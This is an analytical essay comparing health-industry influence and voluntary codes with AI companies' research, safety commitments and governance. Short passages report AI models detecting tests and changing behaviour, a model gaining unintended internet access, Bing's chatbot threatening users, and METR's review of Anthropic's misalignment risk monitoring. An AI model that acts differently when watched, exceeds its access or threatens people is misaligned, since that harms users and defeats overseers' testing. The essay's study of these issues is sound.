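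Researchers still disagree about how much links with companies change the direction of academic research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that these links skew academic agendas, while others found no significant skew. Many of these studies relied on asking researchers, who may not notice what has influenced them.

### Industry ties in technology research

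Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known comparison between technology and tobacco funding in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They likened a leading AI conference in 2019 to an imaginary health conference on tobacco at which cigarette companies paid for many of the speakers and much of the event. They also found that most of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one, a finding recounted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Those data predate ChatGPT, and a grant from years ago is weak evidence about a researcher's present work.

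Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

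| Papers | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one author had a tie that the journal's rules would cover | 49% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| An author worked for a company at the time | 8% |

So readers could learn of fewer than half of the ties from the papers themselves. Of 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, and the most closely connected tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

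The 49% includes papers with only weak ties to companies. A paper with ten authors counts if just one of them has a tie, and the most common tie was past collaboration, which can be as slight as having written a paper with a company's employee. But the method misses a lot of company funding. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of such funding listed had appeared in public records. Their highest estimate, that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, is much less reliable because they had to extrapolate from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

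Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may prefer research that places the blame on users rather than the product, or they may have funded people who already studied misinformation. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not examine whether papers with industry ties reached conclusions more favorable to industry.

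### What companies and universities leave unstudied

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for a similar pattern in AI. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided credit for each paper among the institutions according to their share of its authors.

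Company research concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while most work on ethics and bias came from universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician", "disinformation" and "persuasive". These topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers. The researchers conclude that the companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use.

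But the figure for universities was only 6%. A breakdown by topic, with shares worked out from the study's counts, makes the contrast look weaker still:

| Topic | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
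| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers to medicine and misinformation, but twice as large a share to accuracy. The focus on accuracy fits a commercial explanation, since mistakes annoy paying customers. Neither group wrote much about persuasion and addiction. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12%.

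Keywords are a crude way to find research on risk. A paper that uses a language model to predict share prices counts as a finance paper, and only 18% of the finance papers dealt with safety. The search would also miss a study of chatbots in hospitals if its abstract used other words. The data end in March 2025, before most of the AI agents now in use existed.

Strauss and colleagues blame companies' neglect of certain topics on commercial incentives and a school of thought that worries more about future catastrophes than present harms. Neither explains very well why universities, which have no product to protect, neglect nearly the same topics. The study also discusses a simpler cause, which is that only the companies have records of how people use their models. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier can't get the conversations, and a company that has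 them may prefer not to study them.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence in his veto message. Transformer noted that calls for evidence-based AI policy had suddenly increased, and that many of the people making them opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

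Casper and colleagues answered that a high standard of evidence is unfair when the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. Openly offensive output is easy to measure, but subtler harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

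They therefore distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, and thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, since these would produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures.

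The distinction between substantive and process rules settles more of the dispute than either side suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had also written favourably about transparency requirements, a registry of capable models and reports of harm after release. Casper and colleagues object that the call gave regulators no definite job and set milestones too vague to tell when anyone had reached them. SB 1047 contained both types of rule, including a substantive ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and a process requirement for audits. Someone could consistently demand strong evidence for the ban and much less for the audits. SB 53 kept mostly process rules, and its audit requirement was later removed.

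The critics also print three quotations that urge caution until the evidence is better, and invite readers to guess who said them. One comes from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress writing about SB 1047, and one from an opponent of climate action in 1990. The quotations are strikingly similar, but the same argument can be sound for one danger and not for another. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models cause mass casualties.

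The tobacco industry's record shows that a company can keep raising the standard of proof it demands. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* (Baur, Soskolne and Bero, 2019) lists "impossibly difficult criteria" for proving causes among industry's usual methods. One protection is to specify in advance what evidence would be enough. Bommasani and colleagues proposed something similar, a blueprint that would match possible findings about AI to policy responses.

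Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 academics had ties to for-profit companies that the call did not mention. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. The original document lists only universities and research institutes. In October 2024 the academics added a note that several of them had other affiliations and that the piece reflected their personal views, but they did not identify those individuals or the companies.

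The call's authors should have named the companies from the start, because a legislator might then have read it differently. The omission doesn't make their argument wrong. Baur and colleagues describe a conflict of interest as a risk of bias, not proof of a bad motive. Twelve other authors, for whom the critics report no hidden ties, signed the same text. Casper and colleagues also thank two of the call's authors for discussing the subject with them, which suggests that the two camps were on reasonable terms.

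Many of the scholars who wrote the call later took a position closer to the critics'. In July 2025 they joined a group of 20 who wrote in *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation. The group recommended more disclosure by companies, outside testing before release and legal protection for independent testers. Unlike the call, the *Science* article listed its authors' company roles.

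### When developers publish bad news about their own models

Unlike tobacco companies, AI developers often publish damaging findings about their own products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI publish test results for some dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their assessments of that danger for their newest models. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic has also described people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts.

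According to Legg and colleagues, when Philip Morris's research on whether rats became addicted to nicotine produced unfavorable results, the company ordered the lead scientist to shut the laboratory, kill the animals and never publish. A company that acted this way would be unlikely to announce that its newest product was more dangerous than the last, as AI developers have done. Their reports are real evidence that they are not simply following the tobacco companies' example.

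The reports are weaker evidence that the developers' research is free of bias. Much as drug companies need accurate animal experiments, developers need to know what a model can do before they release it, because they could face lawsuits and stricter laws if someone used it in an attack. An alarming report can also help a developer by showing that it tests thoroughly or by supporting a law it wants. Publishing a finding that a product harms its users in ordinary use would hurt a developer more, and large technology companies have a worse record with such findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would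 have been to protect children's privacy.

Even if all of a company's published reports are true, selective publication could hide facts such as how long the company knew about a problem before disclosing it and how many similar problems it found but did not disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to Casper and colleagues.

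Companies can also easily hide failed remedies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a failed measure against hate speech, though the company has presumably tried some that didn't work. Suppose a developer tests 20 useless safeguards and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer publishes only that result, outsiders will see a study that looks sound but supports a useless safeguard.

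### Measuring the funding effect in AI safety research

Abdalla and Abdalla counted researchers' ties to companies, Strauss and colleagues counted the topics studied, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted both for social media research. None of them measured whether company-funded AI safety studies reach more favourable conclusions than independent ones, so their work provides no AI equivalent of Cochrane's figure of 1.27.

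Identifying industry ties would be the easier part of such a study. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, used a language model to extract disclosed ties from 2,046 studies of three suspected or known causes of cancer. The tool was almost always right when it identified a study as company-funded. But it can find only the ties that authors disclose, and the social media papers suggest that it would miss more than half of them.

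Deciding which conclusions favour the funder is harder for AI research than for drug trials, where the company wants to show that its drug works. An AI developer might want a study to find that its model is safe, because that helps sales, or that models in general are dangerous, because that supports a law it has asked for. Independent funders have preferences too, and some backers of AI safety research have owned shares in a developer. Before reading the results, researchers would have to write down what each funder stood to gain.

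They would also need company and independent studies of the same question, but few exist for the newest models because outsiders seldom get enough access to repeat a developer's tests. Cochrane's comparison of conclusions with results avoids this problem. A reader can check whether a safety study's summary is more reassuring than its data without knowing who paid for the study, even if nobody else has tested the model.

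## Audits of voluntary codes and self-regulation

A company's promise is easier to check than its research because the company has stated in advance what it will do. Health researchers have audited the voluntary codes of food and alcohol companies for years. They check whether companies followed a code and whether the code changed anything, since a company can fully comply by promising only what it already does.

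### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011. Companies and other organisations in England signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said the deal would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By 2017 it had 776 partners.

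*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brings together the results of an independent evaluation. The evaluators had no suitable comparison group and no measurements from before the deal, so they could not measure its overall effect on health. Instead, they examined each step between a pledge and better health separately. They checked existing research to see whether the pledged action was likely to work, read companies' progress reports to see whether the companies had carried it out, and judged whether the companies would have done so anyway.

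Most companies would have acted without England's Public Health Responsibility Deal. The deal probably prompted 26% of the actions on food, 15% of those on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. One business interviewee guessed that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

The pledges were also weak. Most offered consumers information, which rarely changes what people eat or drink. The food pledges left out the measures with the best evidence, such as higher prices and limits on marketing. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal, and 11 of 15 on the alcohol network, including the chair. Six health bodies, among them the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists their reasons: conflicts of interest, a preference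 for weak measures, and uncertainty about what would happen to companies that broke their pledges. Their departure left industry with more control over the pledges.

Some companies also complained that competitors could stay out of the deal, avoid its costs and still benefit from it. A few food companies told the press that they would prefer regulation.

The best figures on harm concern salt. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) used urine samples to track salt intake in England. Between 2003 and 2010, men's average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year. After the deal began, it fell by only 0.11 grams a year, a difference that adds up to about 0.6 grams a day over seven years. The decline in women's intake also slowed. Using a population simulation, Laverty and colleagues estimated that the deal had caused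 about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2018.

These estimates assume that salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate. The decline might have slowed anyway, because manufacturers presumably made the easiest cuts first.

The scheme before the Responsibility Deal was also voluntary. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, published salt targets for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt in products and ran national urine surveys. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% between 2004 and 2011, and in sweet biscuits by 25%. The Responsibility Deal gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. The salt figures suggest that a voluntary scheme works better when government sets the targets and measures the results.

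### Codes on advertising food and alcohol

Many food companies have promised not to advertise unhealthy products to children. *The Impact of Initiatives to Limit the Advertising of Food and Beverage Products* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) found that companies followed their codes almost perfectly according to industry-sponsored reports, while peer-reviewed studies showed that children in several countries still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food.

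If a company sets its own definitions of healthy cereal and children's television, it can obey its code and still advertise sugary cereal to millions of children. An auditor who checks only compliance will find no violations.

Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 studies for WHO in *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*. Of the 33 that compared children's exposure to food marketing with and without a policy, 13 pointed to less exposure, six to no difference and 14 to more. Mandatory policies mostly had good effects, and voluntary ones mostly did not. Where companies used their own nutritional criteria, four of 14 studies pointed to less exposure, compared with seven of 14 where the same criteria applied to everyone.

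Boyland and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low. Fifteen studies compared companies that had signed a code with companies that had not, a design that can understate a code's effect. The companies that sign are often the ones that advertise most to children, so they can look worse even if the code has made them cut back. Studies of the same companies before and after a code avoid this problem. Laws don't always reduce exposure either. One study of Britain's mandatory television rules found no change in how much of this advertising children saw.

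In the United States, alcohol companies promise not to advertise where more than 28.4% of the audience is under the legal drinking age. An advertisement with an audience of ten million can therefore reach 2.8 million underage people without breaking the code. *Harmful Marketing* notes that no independent body monitors or enforces the code. Noel and Babor found that 82% of a small sample of alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one of the industry's content guidelines, according to *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*.

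It is harder to show that this makes people drink more. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, found no sound evidence on whether self-regulation of marketing affects drinking. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* found strong evidence against alcohol companies' claim that their codes work better than laws would, but much of it concerns the marketing young people see rather than their drinking.

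*Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention* (Heenan, Hart and colleagues, 2024) makes the widest comparison, covering 111 studies of rules on tobacco, alcohol, food and pollution in OECD countries. The original researchers judged government regulation effective in 64% of 90 cases and self-regulation ineffective in 93% of 27 cases. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in effectiveness because they partly compare different problems. Governments mostly used laws for tobacco and pollution, and relied more on codes for food and alcohol. Heenan and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, only seven of which measured health itself.

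### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, which included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same subjects.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered them using only what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

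| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the promises | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

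Companies did best on the promises that also helped them sell their products. For example, a developer has a commercial reason to tell customers what its model can do, even without a White House agreement.

The average score for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so those companies may still have protected their models. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company may have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so companies don't have to stay completely silent to be secure.

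High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either and so had nothing to label. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. Because every question counts equally, a company could do nothing about the theft of its models and still score 90%.

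The promises were vague, so the scoring required judgement. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 75.6% of the answers; by chance, they would have agreed on about half. The whole team then settled the disagreements. The audit is a fair guide to which companies explain their practices, but it can't show how many of those practices the promises caused. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report which practices their promises led to in future, which would allow the kind of estimate that Knai and colleagues made for the Responsibility Deal.

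### What happened when promises became costly

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. By that March, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed so far had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

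A company gives up little by publishing a framework, but it could lose its place in the market by stopping work on a profitable model. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, but it removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

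That argument is serious, and food companies made a similar one when they complained about competitors outside the Responsibility Deal. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise companies made at Seoul to hold back a dangerous model, which was not conditional on what their rivals did. Anthropic did later delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though it chose the length of the delay itself.

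OpenAI and Google had already made some of their promises conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every leading developer has a clause like this, one company's weak safeguards can free all the others to weaken theirs.

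Some changes have tightened the rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described new requirements, including safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. It will also review a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI introduced these requirements after pausing work on its most capable models for 11 days because one had gained limited internet access. A company that tightens its own rules after a scare can still weaken them later when a competitor catches up.

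The only penalty for breaking or dropping these promises is usually bad publicity. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so presumably not all of them wanted Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. The statement shows that dropping a promise can damage a company's reputation, but it is not an audit of Anthropic's safety.

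### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

METR came closer to a real audit in October 2026, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

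An audit like the one by Wang and colleagues would count the publication of this report in Anthropic's favour. METR read the argument and found it inadequate, and that finding is much more useful to a regulator than the fact of publication. But outsiders can't check the withheld examples, and METR can't make Anthropic improve its methods or delay a model.

Recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Even a reviewer with full access would face this problem, which food inspectors don't have. A developer could keep its promise to test a model, publish every result honestly and still give a false picture of how the model behaves in use. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, though these are one analyst's ratings.

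### Eight standards for self-regulation

Self-regulation has not failed everywhere. Sharma, Teret and Brownell (2010), in *The Food Industry and Self-Regulation*, contrast its "abject failure" in tobacco with better results in forestry and marine fisheries. One likely reason is that a fishing fleet that empties the sea has nothing left to catch, while a cigarette company loses money when people stop smoking. From these cases they drew eight standards that a scheme should meet. Here is how the two sets of AI promises compare:

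| Standard | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scientists and public-interest groups help write the rules openly | No | No, each company writes its own framework |
| No party has disproportionate power | Doubtful | No, companies choose their own risk limits |
| Specific rules with a scientific basis | Mostly no | Partly |
| Benchmarks set in advance | No | Partly: a publication deadline, but no common risk limits |
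| Compulsory public reporting | Partly: one promise covers it | Partly: companies may withhold sensitive information |
| A procedure for outsiders to object | No | No |
| Evaluation by outsiders whom industry doesn't fund | Not built in, but academics did one | Not built in |
| Regular audits | No | No |

Neither set of promises fully meets any of the eight criteria. The Seoul set does somewhat better because it requires a document that outsiders can read and criticise. Neither set includes clear consequences for companies that fall short, a requirement that Buse, Tanaka and Hawkes (2017) add in *Healthy people and healthy profits?*

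The companies could easily close most of these gaps without a law, by agreeing on common risk limits and paying into an independent fund that chose their auditors. They may have held back because each would then find it much harder to change course later.

### The case for licensed private regulators

Voluntary schemes have some advantages. Buse and colleagues note that they cost the public little and can achieve better compliance than a law nobody enforces. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different methods and follow the same rules in several countries.

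*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes keeping these advantages while adding outside checks. A government would license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be optional, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. Several bodies could compete, each with its own technical standards and methods of checking compliance.

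Ball's main argument for a private body is that it could revise its standards much sooner than a legislature could. Laws that define the frontier by a model's size or training cost go out of date quickly. When developers began to improve models through more training after the first stage, some thresholds missed models that were plainly among the most advanced. Ball would also have the body oversee the whole company, including models used only by staff. It could pass safety information between developers who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

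This would be much better than the Responsibility Deal, because a developer would have to satisfy someone else to get its certificate and would lose valuable protection from misuse claims without it. How much that protection is worth depends on the courts. If certification costs $20 million, a developer that expects misuse claims to cost it $10 million a year will stay out, while one that expects claims of $100 million will join. The protection may also leave victims with nothing when they could otherwise have sued a certified developer.

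Competition between regulators is the main danger. If developers choose who certifies them, a lenient body will attract customers. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' products and could switch agencies. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they work only if the government understands the technology well enough to spot a lax regulator and is willing to act against it. A government with that much expertise could do some of the checking itself.

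### Whether codes delay laws or become them

Health researchers often suspect that companies offer codes to avoid laws. Buse and colleagues list preventing or delaying regulation among the functions of voluntary action, and the tobacco industry's planning papers support this. The evidence from the Responsibility Deal is more mixed. Companies told the evaluators they joined mainly for their reputations and to meet their social responsibility commitments, and less to stave off regulation. Knai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the deal delayed regulation in some cases. That is plausible, but nobody knows which laws the government would have passed without the deal.

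California's SB 53 made AI safety frameworks compulsory only 16 months after companies promised them at the Seoul summit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, trace the same idea through New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and recommend that China require such frameworks too. Seventeen Chinese companies had already signed safety commitments in December 2024, including a promise to assess their models before release. DeepSeek, one of the signatories, has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves, but has not published the results.

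This is good evidence against the view that AI companies' promises have only served to prevent legislation. The promises may still have influenced what the laws require. Legislators who start from a company's framework are likely to let the company decide what the framework contains, as California did. A stricter bill, SB 1047, had failed the year before, so the companies' approach may also have been the only one that could pass.

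SB 53 took effect the month before Anthropic changed its framework in February. The law lets a developer make significant changes to its framework without permission, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore fine a developer for breaking a promise to pause, but not for removing that promise from its framework beforehand.

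## Protective rules from health policy, and whether they would work for AI

SB 53 and similar laws regulate AI developers. Health policy also has rules for the people companies try to influence, including officials, scientists and journal editors. The strictest is Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests.

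### Article 5.3, step by step

Article 5.3 is a single sentence without instructions, so the treaty's members adopted guidelines for it in November 2008, according to WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2013). The full text, WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention*, starts from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". For an official, the main steps are:

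1. **Limit contact.** Meet the industry only when regulating it strictly requires a meeting.
2. **Disclose the contact that occurs.** Hold meetings in public where possible, and publish records of them.
3. **Refuse partnerships.** Turn down joint projects, voluntary codes offered in place of laws, and draft laws written by companies.
4. **Manage conflicts of interest.** Declare and sell any shares in the industry, refuse its gifts, and give notice before taking a job in it. Nobody who works for the industry may sit on a body that sets tobacco policy.
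5. **Give no privileges.** Offer the industry no tax breaks or other incentives.

The guidelines also advise governments to warn the public about the industry's tactics, to penalise companies that supply false information, and to treat corporate good works as marketing. State-owned tobacco companies get no exemption. Article 5.3 itself is binding, but countries apply the guidelines only as far as their own laws allow.

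Britain's experience helps explain the third step. Its first voluntary agreement with the tobacco industry, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on cigarette packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. Compulsory warnings came only in 1991, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

Under a rule like Article 5.3, congressional offices could have asked Anthropic what a clause in its leaked bill would cost the company, but they could not have accepted the company's draft of that clause.

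### How far countries apply it

*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared 24 of the recommendations with the laws, codes and reports of 155 countries. On average, countries had at least partly implemented about four of them (16%). Most of the measures they had adopted came from general rules on conflicts of interest or political donations. Rules written specifically for tobacco usually covered only the health ministry, so companies could still approach finance or trade officials. The researchers probably missed some measures, because only 15 of the 104 governments they emailed replied.

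By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one protective measure, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of 17 Indian states. But according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), only 44% of the 129 members that filed reports had limits on unnecessary contact with the tobacco industry, or about 57 of the treaty's 183 members.

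*Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) explains why officials find Article 5.3 of the tobacco control treaty hard to apply. Most departments expect to consult the businesses they affect, and some exist to promote those businesses. In Uganda, officials widely saw the article as the health ministry's job (*'That is a Ministry of Health thing'*). India requires large companies to fund social projects, which conflicts with the advice to avoid the tobacco industry's social projects.

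Even countries that closely follow the article disclose little. British departments disclose that they met tobacco companies but don't publish full minutes, according to the UK chapter of the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*. A change of government can also undo good performance. Assunta and Dela Rosa (2025) report in the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* that New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd in two years as a new government reversed the country's tobacco policies.

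### Whether it works

The best statistical evidence comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*. They compared interference scores for 30 countries with the strength of each country's tobacco policies. Countries with interference scores ten points higher, on a 100-point scale, scored about 0.9 points lower on a policy scale from 6 to 29. The result was similar for 72 countries.

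The correlation is modest, and Article 5.3 may not be the cause. A government determined to reduce smoking will probably pass strict laws and also limit its dealings with the industry. The interference index also counts benefits that governments give the industry, so a weak tobacco policy can itself raise the score. Ralston and colleagues call the evidence on national effects limited, although their case studies show that the measures can change how officials behave.

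The case for copying Article 5.3 therefore depends mostly on its logic and on the record of how tobacco companies used their access. Four other safeguards have narrower aims, so some are easier to test.

### Public registers of payments

In the United States, companies that make drugs and medical devices must report almost everything of value they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, travel and consulting fees. The government has published these reports since 2014 in a database called Open Payments, which now covers roughly $13 billion a year. Its most important feature is that the companies do the reporting, so a fee appears in the database even if the doctor forgets or hides it.

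Using the register, DeJong and colleagues (2016) found in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns* that doctors who had accepted even one meal promoting a drug prescribed more of it than doctors who had accepted none. Most of the meals cost less than $20. The difference may partly be because sales representatives bought meals for doctors who already liked the drug, but nobody could have studied the question on this scale without the register.

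Patients have made much less use of the payments register. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) found in a national survey that about two-thirds of patients had recently seen a doctor who took industry payments, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had. Disclosure has not stopped the payments either. Their total value has grown since 2014, partly because Congress added nurses and other professions to the register.

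AI has no equivalent register of industry payments to researchers. Lobbying filings cover only money spent to influence officials, and academic journals rely on authors to declare their ties to industry, which social media researchers often fail to do. A register for AI would have to cover grants, consulting fees, shares and free computing power, which can be worth more to an academic than cash.

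In late 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The public learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. A legal duty on OpenAI to report the payment would have overridden such a contract.

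### Conflicted experts on scientific panels

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, a WHO body, decides whether substances cause cancer. It keeps experts with relevant conflicts of interest out of the working groups that make these decisions. If such an expert has essential knowledge, the agency can invite them as a specialist who answers questions but takes no part in the evaluation. Companies may also send observers.

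The FDA, which approves drugs and regulates tobacco, has been more lenient, so researchers could measure the effect of conflicted members' votes. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the committees that advise the agency on drugs. At least one member had a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would usually have made the result less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority.

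Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Exclusion therefore matters most for experts who depend on one company and for votes likely to be close. But vote counts don't measure any influence a member has on colleagues during the discussion.

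The two main international panels on AI have lighter rules than the cancer agency. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on risks from advanced AI. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of the 2025 edition, which let them point out errors, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content.

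The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an affiliation. The rules exclude UN employees but not AI company employees. That is a weak safeguard for a panel whose summaries governments may treat as neutral. The UN could strengthen it by giving company experts a non-voting role like the cancer agency's.

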